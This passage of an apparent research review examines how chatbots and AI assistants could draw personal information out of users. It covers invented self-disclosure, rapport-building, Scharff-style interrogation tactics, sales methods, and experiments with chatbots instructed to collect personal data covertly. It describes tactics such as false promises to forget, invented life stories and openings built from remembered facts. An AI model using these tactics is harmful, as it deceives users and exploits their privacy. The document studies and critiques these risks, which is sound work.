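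The comparison with the control group also doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot's disclosures, because those students missed several minutes of friendly small talk as well. Some of them said that using the chatbot was like talking to a stranger or filling in a survey. It is fairer to compare the two groups that did have small talk. Between those groups, more disclosure by the chatbot brought significantly longer answers, but the difference in how deeply people revealed their feelings was not significant.

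The interviews afterwards give some support to the idea of a debt. One student in the high-disclosure group recalled that the chatbot had shared its own experiences and thoughts, and added, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." Another looked forward to hearing its opinions. A third was disappointed when it gave no advice in return and concluded that it did not care what they had shared. This student had apparently accepted the chatbot as a partner in an exchange and expected it to reciprocate.

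Many students in all three groups gave a different reason for speaking freely: the chatbot was not human. They did not feel embarrassed in front of it or worry about how it would react. Several said they felt this way even though they knew researchers might read their answers. A machine can therefore have an advantage over a human listener before it discloses anything about itself.

Lee also describes an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues in which a virtual counselor told life stories either as its own or as someone else's. Users seemed more engaged when the stories were in the first person, and they did not report any feeling of dishonesty, although they knew they were talking to a program. An invented life may therefore engage users more than an honest example does, but users who enjoy a story won't necessarily respond with one of their own.

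A larger experiment tested whether people match the depth of what a chatbot reveals. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Dialoging Resonance*, had 372 people discuss films and the pandemic with a chatbot that then recommended a film or a way to relieve anxiety. One version stated only facts about itself, such as which films it remembered watching. A second added opinions, and a third added feelings. A fourth started with facts and went deeper only when the user did.

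People wrote longer replies as the chatbot revealed more. In the conversations about the pandemic, replies averaged 9.7 words after a factual remark, 11.5 after an opinion and 12.4 after an emotional remark. The replies also became more personal, as judged by a program that sorted them into facts, opinions and feelings.

This second effect was small. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four differences that Liang and colleagues report. The program also counted exclamation marks and emoji as emotional disclosure, so part of the effect may be people copying a livelier style.

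People seldom disclosed as deeply as the chatbot did, and their most common level was usually one or two steps below its own. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that a chatbot meant to encourage disclosure should reveal more than its designers want the user to reveal, instead of matching the user. Their advice is for designers, but training could produce the same tactic by trial and error.

Much of what the chatbot revealed was untrue, such as its claim that good films relaxed it after a long day's work. Nobody objects to such claims in the comments that Liang and colleagues quote. One person liked hearing that comedy was the chatbot's favorite genre, and another complained that the purely factual version had no opinions of its own. But these topics were harmless, and people may mind an invented taste in films less than an invented bereavement.

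Disclosure by a chatbot does not reliably make people feel more friendship toward it. In *You Go First* (2023), 86 people talked to what they thought was a chatbot but was controlled by a person. It either answered their disclosures with its own or did not. People trusted the disclosing version more and found it more empathetic, but their feelings of friendship did not differ significantly between the two.

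### Experiments since 2025

These older chatbots mostly followed scripts. Language models can produce a fitting confidence on any subject, and may do so without being asked. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, using a written version of Aron's procedure with 492 students. After answering each question, participants read their partner's answer to it. Real students had written some of these answers in advance. PaLM 2, an older Google model, generated the others from a one-sentence instruction to invent six students and answer for them.

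When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones after talking about emotional subjects, averaging 4.48 and 3.85 on a scale of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. Small talk produced no significant difference. The model had not been instructed to be confiding, but the invented students' answers contained more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, which Kleinert and colleagues used as their measure of self-disclosure.

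The evidence that this led participants to disclose more is weaker. Their own answers scored 34.8 on the same measure with an invented partner and 33.3 with a real one, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The correlation between a partner's self-disclosure and the participant's was 0.18, so the partner's self-disclosure accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the participant's.

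These emotional conversations also had only 12 sets of answers, six from each source, and the model's answers generally scored higher than the humans'. Any other difference between a model's writing and a student's, such as polish or good cheer, could have produced the same correlation. And a count of words like "I", "happy" and "family" does not show whether someone has revealed a fact or how private it was.

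Some participants in a second study were told that their partner was an AI. They felt less close to it (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote 8% less, averaging 182 words instead of 198. What they did write was just as personal, with the share of self-disclosing words unchanged at about 34. If this holds for ordinary assistants, telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them much.

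A much smaller experiment found that an introduction alone can change how much people say. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. Gouldner's sense of debt seems to require someone real to owe, so this looks more like habit. But people's answers to D12 were more emotional, and they rated it as slightly friendlier.

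Other recent results go against the idea that people disclose more to a more intimate chatbot. *Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis with 94 participants, compared a chatbot that revealed nothing about itself with one that shared facts and one that claimed to have felt overwhelmed during exams too. Trust, comfort and willingness to disclose did not differ significantly among the three. But people who used the emotional chatbot reported a significantly more negative change in their willingness to share. Shan suggests that it may have seemed inauthentic or made them uncomfortable.

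Participants in that experiment played a fictional student and rated how much they would be willing to say, so nobody revealed anything real. The thesis is also inconsistent about whether each person met one chatbot or all three. The experiment is a reason to doubt that emotional confidences always encourage disclosure, but not strong evidence that they backfire.

The idea that intimacy can come too soon has firmer support. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared a chatbot that called itself a companion and said it would remember the user with one that called itself a stranger and said it would forget. Each participant talked with one of the chatbots on two different days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and lost relationships.

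When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion, which some found intrusive. When hobbies came first, that difference in comfort was no longer significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. Aron's questions also start with easy subjects. The greater comfort with the stranger resembles the way people sometimes confide in someone on a train whom they will never meet again.

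The promise to forget was not quite true, because Cox and colleagues logged the messages for debugging and to count words, although they did not read them. An assistant might therefore elicit personal facts as well by falsely promising to forget them as by confiding something false. The false promise would not rely on disclosure reciprocity, and users could not check it.

Invented experiences can also fail when people ask about them. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people worked on a task with a robot that mentioned conversations it had supposedly had with others. One participant asked for more and found that "it seemed to run out of details." Another wanted to hear about the robot itself and learned little beyond how many ways it could move. Some participants may not have recognized the robot's stories as self-disclosure. Participants did disclose more when the robot directly prompted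 them to respond, but not during the rest of the interaction.

A language model can make up as many details as a user asks for, and it could also choose a story to suit the listener. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* reviews studies suggesting that a chatbot's self-disclosure helps only if users find it relevant and appropriate. The paper's own approach is to give the AI a persona that shares the user's present concern. For the user who is behind on the rent, that would be someone who has also struggled to pay it. The scripted chatbots could not read a person's situation closely enough to invent a match, so their results may understate what a current assistant could do.

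What a user has disclosed also affects how a model replies. Kwok and colleagues had a language model play users who revealed more or less about themselves over a conversation, then compared how other models replied to equally revealing messages. The replies differed depending on what the user had revealed earlier, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of these differences were still detectable after the user returned to small talk for four turns.

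They also compared models with human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. For several kinds of behavior, the gap between the two was most consistent when the person seeking help began to pull back, which is how people often signal, without saying so, that they have shared enough.

### Disclosure, warmth and questions

A single message can combine several ways of drawing someone out. In one exchange from Liang and colleagues, the chatbot says it is a huge fan of movies and finds them relaxing, then asks whether the user enjoys them too. The user replies that good movies make them feel better. The user could be responding to the chatbot's disclosure, its friendly tone or simply the question.

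To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary them independently, using versions that confide without warmth and versions that are warm without confiding, each with and without a question. None of the chatbot experiments described here did this. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the emotional version both expressed empathy and talked about its own feelings. The emotional chatbot in Shan's thesis sympathized and confided in the same sentence.

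People seem to disclose more to a warm listener even when the listener confides nothing. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reviews studies in which people disclosed more to listeners who seemed warm and did not judge them, to robots they saw as more empathetic, and to language models that replied with empathy instead of facts. An assistant can reply kindly to a user with a bad knee without inventing an injury of its own. If warmth is the main reason people open up to a chatbot that confides in them, developers could forbid invented experiences without reducing disclosure much.

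Warmth is hard to separate from disclosure, however, because disclosing can make a chatbot seem warmer. In *You Go First*, people found the disclosing chatbot more empathetic, and Liang and colleagues' emotional chatbot seemed warmer to its users. If confidences work by making a machine seem kind, a study that held perceived warmth constant might remove part of their effect.

The best evidence on questions comes from Mitsuku, also known as Kuki, a scripted chatbot that presents itself as an 18-year-old from Leeds. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 420 conversations between the chatbot and 60 people, who each talked to it seven times over three weeks. Coders split the conversations into short statements and marked each as a disclosure, a question or something else. Questions made up 28% of the chatbot's statements and 21% of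 the users', while disclosures made up 23% and 25%, respectively.

For each additional percentage point of questions in Mitsuku's side of a conversation, the share of disclosures in the person's side rose by about half a point. More intimate questions also went with more intimate disclosures. Mitsuku's own disclosures were not significantly related to how often people disclosed in return or to how intimate their disclosures were. None of these relationships grew stronger over the three weeks.

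This counts against the idea that a chatbot needs to confide in people to learn about them, but not decisively. Croes and colleagues did not control what Mitsuku said, and a talkative user might have prompted it to ask more questions. Part of the result is nearly automatic, since anyone who answers "Where do you live?" has disclosed something. The estimate for the intimacy of people's disclosures was positive but very imprecise, so the study could easily have missed an effect of Mitsuku's confidences. And confidences from a self-described robot girl with repetitive scripts may not have been very convincing.

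For most facts, then, an assistant has little reason to do more than ask. Confiding something first would help more on subjects where people tend to refuse or evade questions, such as debt or abuse. Lee's experiment comes closest to testing this, because the chatbot asked every group the same sensitive questions and only the earlier small talk differed. Even on those questions, a chatbot that confided a lot got longer answers than one that confided a little, but the answers did not disclose facts or feelings in significantly more depth.

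## How interviewers and salespeople draw people out

Police interviewers, intelligence officers and salespeople often need facts that people would rather withhold. They sometimes get these facts by confiding in the person, but they also have methods that don't involve confiding. Psychologists have compared some of these methods with direct questions by counting the facts each produced. That count is more relevant to rewarding AI assistants for knowing their users than the length or intimacy of an answer is.

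### Rapport in interviews

Most guides to interviewing recommend building *rapport*, a relationship of ease, attention and trust between two speakers. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts*, collected 35 studies of how rapport affects what adults disclose. They distinguish mutual rapport that develops on its own from *professional rapport-building*, in which one person deliberately tries to create it. An interviewer might use the interviewee's name, ask about their family, smile, summarize what they have said or share something personal. The interviewee may not feel any rapport as a result.

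Of the 35 studies, 32 at least partly supported the idea that rapport increases disclosure. For example, Walsh and Bull analyzed real interviews with suspects and found that interviewers who were good at building and keeping rapport were five times more likely to get a good result, such as a comprehensive account or a full confession.

In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013) studied 418 video recordings of 58 police interrogators questioning terrorism suspects. They scored the interrogators on habits borrowed from *motivational interviewing*, a counseling method that includes showing empathy and respecting the other person's right to decide. They also scored how interrogators and suspects treated each other, and how much useful evidence each interview produced about motives, people, places and times.

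Suspects behaved more constructively with interrogators who had these habits, and suspects who behaved constructively gave more evidence. Even a little counterproductive behavior by an interrogator went with worse behavior from the suspect and less evidence. But nobody assigned interrogators a style at random, and a cooperative suspect probably makes any interrogator more pleasant. Courts later convicted every recorded suspect, so the recordings don't show how innocent people respond.

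Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked interrogators and former detainees to recall a particular session. According to the British Psychological Society, disclosure was 14 times more likely to come early when the interrogator had tried to build rapport. This figure may be too high, since people who parted on good terms may remember the interview as friendlier than it was.

An assistant rewarded for knowing its user gains nothing from extra talk if the information is wrong. Relatively few of the studies that Gabbert and colleagues collected measured accuracy, because researchers seldom know what happened in real cases. Experiments with eyewitnesses avoid this problem. In two of them, people reported more accurate details to an interviewer who had built rapport. In a third, by Vallano and Schreiber Compo, rapport made people's recall more accurate and less vulnerable to misinformation,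 but only when they answered open-ended questions. But witnesses usually have little reason to hide anything, so these experiments may show more about memory than about candor.

Building rapport and listening actively don't always work. Kelly and colleagues found that real interrogators often tried to build rapport, but this had no significant effect on whether suspects confessed. In an experiment by Duke and colleagues, an approach that focused on withholding, which the researchers expected to make people anxious, got more information than one that focused on cooperation. People reported high rapport with both approaches. Beune and colleagues found that active listening made some suspects less willing to give information, depending on their cultural background.

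These studies seldom isolate the effect of an interviewer's own disclosures. In one typical script, the interviewer used the person's name, shared something personal to encourage the person to do the same, and listened actively, so any of these could have produced the effect. Four of the studies used virtual interviewers, and in one of those, by Kang and Gratch, socially anxious people revealed more to virtual counselors that told intimate human back stories. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure rapport. Brouillard et al. (2024) reviewed 126 measures of it in *Addressing Current Issues in Assessing Professional Rapport*.

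The University of Georgia's *Study shows less can be more when building rapport in interviews* describes an experiment that tested some rapport-building techniques separately. The researcher, Novotny, interviewed 80 people about their personal histories and listened actively to all of them. With some, he also talked about things in his own life that they supposedly had in common. With others, he copied their posture. He did both with a third group and neither with a fourth.

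*A laboratory study comparing the effectiveness of verbal and nonverbal rapport-building techniques in interviews* (2021) reports that people were more willing to discuss personal topics when Novotny claimed to have things in common with them than when he did this and also copied their posture. He thinks the combination probably seemed forced. Gabbert and colleagues similarly warn that people who notice an interviewer trying to build rapport may trust the interviewer less. Novotny made up some of the similarities but not others, so the experiment cannot show whether invented similarities work as well as real ones.

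*Unexplored interactions disentangling trustworthiness trust and rapport*, from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes a simulated job interview in a chat window, the setting most like a conversation with an assistant. Interviewers who tried to build rapport got no more sensitive information than those who did not, but people told less to an interviewer who seemed untrustworthy. If this holds for assistants, an invented story might lead users to reveal little more when they believe it and much less when they don't.

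### The Scharff technique

Hanns Scharff interrogated Allied prisoners for Germany during the Second World War and became known for getting information through friendly conversation. He studied captured training manuals and his colleagues' interrogations to learn how prisoners resisted. Prisoners tried to say little and to work out what he wanted to know so that they could withhold it, but they saw no point in withholding what he already knew.

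The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Simon Oleszkiewicz, with several colleagues, turned his methods into five tactics that they could test:

- The interviewer is friendly.
- The interviewer doesn't press for information, and leaves openings for the other person to add something.
- The interviewer starts by recounting what they already know in enough detail to suggest that they know much more. Anyone who wants to look cooperative then has to add something.
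- The interviewer states a claim and waits for the other person to confirm or deny it. An officer who doesn't know whether an attack will happen on Friday or Monday might say that it will happen on Friday.
- The interviewer treats anything new as unimportant or already known.

The fitness assistant's false assumption, "cost isn't an issue for you", works in the same way as the claim about Friday.

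In the experiments, volunteers play sources who know about a planned terrorist attack. They have a reason to help the interviewer and a reason to protect the people behind the attack, so they want to reveal something but not too much. The interviewer uses either Scharff's tactics or the *direct approach*, a mixture of open and specific questions. The researchers then count the facts each source revealed that the interviewer did not already know.

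They also measure how far sources underestimate what they gave away. In one version, sources mark on a checklist after the interview which facts they think they revealed and which they think the interviewer already knew. Suppose a source revealed six new facts but believes the interviewer already knew four of them. The source thinks they gave away only two, an underestimate of four.

A source may remember every word they said and be wrong only about what the interviewer already knew. Similarly, a user could remember mentioning a second job to an assistant without realizing that the assistant hadn't known about it.

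Oleszkiewicz (2016), in *Eliciting human intelligence*, reports three experiments, with 60, 119 and 200 people. In each, a version of Scharff's technique produced more new information than the direct approach, and sources interviewed this way underestimated how much they had revealed. In the two smaller experiments, those questioned directly overestimated how much they had revealed.

In the experiment with 119 people, sources also gave more new information when the claims included the correct answer than when some of the claims were wrong. This suggests that people confirm a correct guess more readily than they correct a mistaken one. An interviewer who doesn't know the answer can't be sure of making a correct claim, but an assistant with a good user model would often guess correctly. This kind of elicitation might therefore work better as the assistant gets better at inference. The false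 assumption about money may be less effective than a true one.

In *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, Luke (2020) concludes that the technique gets more new information, makes interviewers seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. He also wants measures that correspond more clearly to practical results.

Some experiments showed only part of this pattern. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman had 180 people prepare in groups of three before separate interviews. The two approaches produced equal amounts of new information. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), in which each source was interviewed three times, the technique produced more new information, but there was no statistically significant tendency for sources to underestimate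 how much they had given.

Tests with professionals are more demanding because experienced interviewers can use their own methods instead of a fixed list of questions. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained 32 of 64 Norwegian police officers who work with informants. The trained officers learned more than the others while asking an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 8.

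A similar experiment with 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers, who interviewed 74 students by phone, did not repeat that success. Officers with two and a half hours of training in the technique obtained an average of 4.9 new facts from each student, and the others obtained 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups got little of what the students knew. But the trained officers asked fewer than eight questions on average, compared with 34 for the untrained officers, and finished their calls about four minutes sooner. Across both groups, the number of questions had no measurable relation to the number of new facts.

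The students' impressions differed more than the results did. Students who had talked to untrained officers thought they had revealed 7.3 new facts, far more than they actually had, while those who had talked to trained officers thought they had revealed 5.4, which was about right. The second group also felt less sure of what the officers were after, although their guesses were just as accurate.

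The technique therefore left these students with a realistic idea of how much they had revealed, whereas people who were asked a stream of questions felt they had revealed more than they had. That feeling may help them, because someone who thinks they have said too much can stop. An assistant that asks few questions would not give its users that feeling.

The more an officer recounted at the start, the more the students underestimated what they had revealed. Students interviewed by trained officers also underestimated this more when the officer made more claims for them to confirm. Officers who used either tactic more did not tend to get more new facts. These correlations are tentative because there were so few officers, but they suggest that what makes people unaware of giving information may differ from what makes them give it.

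Students played the sources in this experiment, and CREST's *The A to Z of information elicitation* notes that most research on elicitation still relies on undergraduates. Techniques may work less well with people of other ages and cultures. Granhag and Oleszkiewicz took part in much of the research on the technique they developed, so more tests by other groups would help.

### What salespeople do

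Salespeople need to know about their customers for much the same reason the fitness assistant needs to know about its users. *How First Impressions of a Customer Impact Effectiveness* (Evans, Kleine and colleagues, 2000) describes a salesperson's first impression as a starting point for probing what the customer needs. Salespeople usually ask such questions openly, and the customer can see why. For example, someone buying running shoes expects to be asked about their knees.

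Even so, people notice that they are giving up some privacy. In an experiment in Söderlund's *Employee encouragement of self-disclosure in the service encounter*, customers whom an employee encouraged to talk about themselves felt the service was more tailored to them but also worried more about their privacy.

Sales researchers have also studied self-disclosure. Jacobs, Evans and colleagues (2001), in *Disclosure and Its Reciprocity as Predictors of Key Outcomes*, examined whether disclosure and its reciprocity predict how a first sales meeting turns out. Tam and Wong (2001), in *Interactive selling*, surveyed customers of a British insurance company in Hong Kong and found that a salesperson's self-disclosure was one of the influences on future business. But a survey cannot rule out that salespeople confide more in customers who already intend to stay.

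Two experiments with 475 people found the opposite. In *The effect of frontline employees' personal self-disclosure on consumers' encounter experience* (Andersson, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2016), employees who disclosed personal information in a one-time encounter seemed less competent and more superficial, and customers were less inclined to reciprocate. The length of the relationship may explain the difference. An insurance customer might deal with the same person for years, but a personal disclosure from a shop assistant the customer will never see again can look like a sales tactic. An AI assistant in its first conversation with a user is closer to the shop assistant.

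For *Development of long-term B2B customer relationships*, Koponen and Julkunen (2022) interviewed Scandinavian salespeople who had spent more than ten years selling to other companies. Early conversations with a customer covered the weather, family and pets. If the relationship went well, the two might later talk about their hobbies over a round of golf, and eventually about private matters.

One of the salespeople explained, "You can't ask about personal things", but said that you can tell a customer a lot about yourself, such as where you live and how you get to work. Sharing these details is polite even when asking for them isn't, and it can invite the customer to share theirs. The salesperson wasn't necessarily trying to learn the customer's address, since many of those interviewed simply valued the relationship.

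Confiding in customers also has drawbacks for salespeople. Some of those interviewed kept their distance to protect their privacy, or because they worried about treating one customer better than another. Others thought socializing was a waste of time if it didn't help sales. An assistant that makes up a story about a difficult winter faces none of these drawbacks.

People don't always work the way they describe in interviews, so recordings of real meetings are valuable. In *Tell me more*, Niemi and Pullins (2020) analyzed videos of 12 first meetings between salespeople and business customers to find what led the customers to disclose information. They found four tactics: salespeople worked their expertise into the conversation, mentioned other clients whose situation was relevant, showed that they had prepared for the meeting, and showed concern for the customer's interests.

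None of these tactics involves confiding something personal. A salesperson who shows they have prepared is doing something that resembles Scharff's opening, but they don't have to pretend to know more than they do. The tactics were more common in meetings that moved the relationship forward, but there were only 12 meetings, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

Kaski, Niemi and Pullins, in *Rapport building in authentic B2B sales interactions*, compared what 14 salespeople said they did with videos of seven of them at work. They concluded that actions the salesperson initiated had little influence on rapport, which depended more on what the two people did together. They cite a recording from an earlier study by Clark and colleagues, in which a customer says, "It's all trial and error." The salesperson agrees and adds that these things take a long time to evaluate, and the customer agrees.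 An assistant could agree and add to a user's remark in this way without claiming any experience of its own.

### What the other person knows

A suspect knows that a conversation with the police is an interview, and in many countries the police must tell suspects they may remain silent. A buyer knows that a salesperson hopes to sell something and can trust the friendliness less. Both can decide in advance what not to reveal.

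Scharff's methods show that knowing you are being interrogated gives only limited protection against covert elicitation. His prisoners knew they were talking to an enemy interrogator, and some had been trained to resist one. They could still misjudge which facts he lacked and which of his remarks were meant to draw out information.

A person who asks the fitness assistant for advice may not think of the conversation as an interview or a sale. They may not know that training rewarded the assistant for learning about them, or that a story about a gym membership might help it do so. They are therefore less likely to plan what to keep back.

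A cooperative user is easier to draw out, but a covert method also adds less. In Oleszkiewicz's experiment with 200 people, the Scharff technique had its greatest advantage with less cooperative sources. Likewise, the fitness assistant would gain more from an indirect approach when seeking a sensitive fact, such as the user's income, than when asking about a bad knee.

The Scharff technique, in which an interviewer pretends to know everything, is hard to use on a stranger from an unknown group because the interviewer has no facts to recount. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations already has such facts. It could open with "I know things have been tight since you took the second job" and wait for the user to fill in the rest. If the facts come from the user's own messages, the assistant wouldn't need to say anything false.

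### Professional limits and whom rapport serves

The main international standard for official questioning is the Méndez Principles, which a group of experts published in 2021 and named after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture. They call for interviewers to build rapport rather than coerce confessions. They also require safeguards, including telling people their rights and giving them access to a lawyer. The principles cover intelligence and military interviews as well as police ones, but are not legally binding.

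Some researchers who study rapport go further, writing in CREST's *Persuasion and influence or genuine connection and rapport* that interviewers should try to understand people and "not trick, influence, or manipulate the truth out of interviewees". They think the suspect should decide whether to talk, without pressure either way from the police or the lawyer. Feigning a lack of interest or exaggerating one's knowledge seems unlikely to meet this standard.

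Sales rules deal more with the purpose of a conversation than with its methods. European Union law forbids traders to give consumers the false impression that they are not acting as traders. It also requires investment advisers to ask clients about their finances and goals, because the advice must suit the client. These rules don't prevent a salesperson from mentioning their own children in the hope that a customer will talk about theirs. An assistant that draws out facts only to improve its user model isn't selling anything, so a ban on disguising a sale may not cover it.

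One could object that this makes rapport sound more sinister than it is. A witness at ease may remember more, and a customer who explains their situation is more likely to get something that suits them. For someone under interrogation, the alternative to a friendly interviewer may be a brutal one. One in five detainees in Goodman-Delahunty's study reported treatment that amounts to torture. By the same reasoning, an assistant that puts people at ease may simply be a better assistant.

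There is evidence that respect, attention and careful preparation can help people talk, and an interviewer can use all three openly. But an interviewer can also use rapport against the person's interests. Alison and colleagues judged interviews by the evidence they produced, which benefits the police and perhaps the public, but not necessarily the suspect.

The case for hiding one's purpose is weaker. Concealment helped the police officers who worked with informants, but the military officers who used it learned no more than their colleagues. In the laboratory, the people questioned often underestimated how much they had revealed, which does not benefit them even when concealment produces more facts. An assistant that learns about a user's bad knee to recommend safe exercise has no comparable need to hide what it wants to know.

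## What happens when chatbots are told to collect personal facts

Researchers can compare ways of getting people to share personal facts by giving the same language model different instructions. In the largest experiment of this kind, 502 people talked to chatbots, most of which had instructions to collect personal data (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*).

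### Four styles and three models

The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining four conversation styles with three language models. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked. They thought the study was about their experience with a chatbot. They learned its real purpose only afterwards, and could then withdraw their data.

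The *ordinary* chatbot had no instructions about personal data. The *direct* chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. The *benefit-first* chatbot answered the user's request and then asked for personal data. The *reciprocal* chatbot did the same, but it also offered sympathy and emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judging the user and promised confidentiality.

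"Reciprocal" is a loose name for this last style, because the chatbot's stories were supposed to be about other people and it had no instructions to confide anything of its own. The style also combined the stories with kindness and a promise of secrecy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

To count what people revealed, the researchers had a language model search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and add up the items it found. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the model's, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the count gives a first name the same weight as a diagnosis and doesn't distinguish true information from false.

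### Which chatbot collected the most

People revealed the most to the direct and benefit-first chatbots, which did not differ significantly from each other. They revealed significantly less to the reciprocal chatbot and even less to the ordinary one, usually almost nothing. People most often mentioned their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned their health or income less often.

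Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the benefit-first chatbot would collect the most personal data. It may have had no advantage because the direct chatbot was more helpful than they intended. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot answered the user's request before asking for any data, although nobody had instructed it to.

The reciprocal and benefit-first chatbots both answered and then asked, so comparing them helps show what the reciprocal style contributes. The reciprocal chatbot, which added sympathy, stories and promises, collected fewer facts. By the researchers' coding, the three data-seeking chatbots asked for personal information about equally often, so asking less doesn't seem to explain the difference.

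The kind of question may explain the difference. People who used the reciprocal chatbot said its questions followed from what they were discussing. The other two often asked for a name, age or city regardless of the topic. Short answers to such questions quickly raise the total when every item counts equally.

The reciprocal chatbot's lead over the ordinary one is less informative. In 85% of its conversations, the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal data, so any chatbot that kept asking would probably have learned more.

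How much the chatbots collected also depended on the model. The largest, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, collected more than the two smaller ones. It tended to ask several questions at once, and people thought it asked for too much, though they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Mistral 7B collected the least, largely because it often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. All three models are now well out of date, and a current model would probably follow such instructions more consistently.

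### Which chatbot people trusted and told the truth

In a questionnaire after the conversation, participants who had talked to the direct or benefit-first chatbot were more likely to say that it had asked for too much and that its questions were irrelevant or unjustified. They also saw a greater risk to their privacy than users of the reciprocal chatbot did. The reciprocal chatbot did not differ significantly from the ordinary one in how much users trusted it or in how relevant and justified they found its questions.

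The conversations and comments follow a similar pattern. People showed discomfort with the questions in about 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit-first one. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another asked the benefit-first chatbot for advice on changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age, which would not have improved the advice.

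No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, but a few people disliked parts of its manner, particularly the stories, which they called "inauthentic" and "unnecessary". No one complained about its supportive tone. This fits the earlier evidence that a warm listener can get people to open up without sharing anything personal in return.

People also seem to have lied to it less, according to a questionnaire that asked whether they had given the chatbot false information. Zhan and colleagues checked the answers of a sample of 70 people who admitted lying and 70 who said they had been truthful, comparing what each had told the chatbot with details such as age and country in their Prolific records. They could check 41 of those who admitted lying, and 40 had given false information. They could check 20 of those who said they had been truthful, and 17 had told the truth.

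The 40 confirmed liars had talked to different chatbots:

| Chatbot | Personal facts collected | Confirmed liars |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most, level with benefit-first | 16 (40%) |
| Benefit-first | Most, level with direct | 17 (42.5%) |
| Reciprocal | Fewer | 4 (10%) |
| Ordinary | Fewest | 3 (7.5%) |

The 10% for the reciprocal chatbot is its share of all confirmed liars, not the proportion of its users who lied or the proportion of the information they gave it that was false. The four styles had about the same number of participants, so the gap between 4 liars and 16 or 17 is still informative. In the questionnaire, people were also significantly more likely to report giving false or incomplete data to the direct and benefit-first chatbots. The ordinary chatbot's low number is less informative, because it seldom asked questions and so gave people few occasions to lie.

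### The "clear winner"

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner" for its balance between what the chatbot collected and how people felt about it. The reciprocal chatbot learned much more than the ordinary one without arousing the suspicion that the other two did. It did not collect the most data, however, and the researchers write that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

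The paper's introduction is worded less carefully. It calls the reciprocity techniques "most effective in collecting more personal data", which a reader could easily take to mean that the reciprocal chatbot collected the most. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), also describes the reciprocal chatbots as the most effective and omits that the other two data-seeking styles collected more. It adds that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, a figure that does not appear in the text of the paper.

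The experiment also does not show that the reciprocal chatbot collected the most true facts, because the researchers checked whether some people had lied but not what share of all the facts was true. Suppose the direct chatbot obtained ten facts from each person, while the reciprocal chatbot obtained six, all true. The direct chatbot would have more true facts if three of its ten were false, but fewer if five were. The share of facts that are true matters for an assistant rewarded for knowing its user.

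### A chatbot compared with a form

A form is about the most open way to ask for personal data. Zhan and colleagues gave an optional one to 50 new people and told them they would chat with a chatbot afterwards. On the form, the researchers promised a more personalized conversation in return for up to 14 details, such as income and religion, plus anything else people wanted to add.

Only 12 people (24%) filled in any of it. The researchers compared this with two groups from the main experiment that had used the largest model. In those groups, 39 of the 40 people who talked to the benefit-first chatbot revealed personal information, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal one.

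The paper also compares 6% for the form with 84% to 88% for the chatbots, but these figures measure different things. The 6% is the share of people who completed every field, which was three people, while the chatbot figures are the average shares of the chatbots' questions that people answered. Someone who completed 12 of the form's 15 fields would count as a failure by the first measure but score 80% by the second, so the 24% is the fairer number to use.

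The form also produced worse answers. Four people gave false information, including all three who completed every field. Three people filled in the space for anything else, but wrote only that they liked country music, liked to travel, or loved their family and enjoyed reading. By contrast, a participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice said that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the relationship.

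The form let people refuse everything with one click, before they had received any help. A chatbot asks for one or two facts at a time, when the person is already talking and has usually just received an answer. The person has to refuse each question separately, and ignoring one can feel rude. The benefit-first chatbot used no sympathy or stories and still did far better than the form, so most of the advantage seems to come from holding a conversation. Developers who want to know more about their users could get much of that advantage by asking openly in the chat.

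### Chatbots that adapt their tactics

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chatbot could obtain a particular kind of fact without making people suspicious. Their team is at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is separate from Zhan's, despite the similar names.

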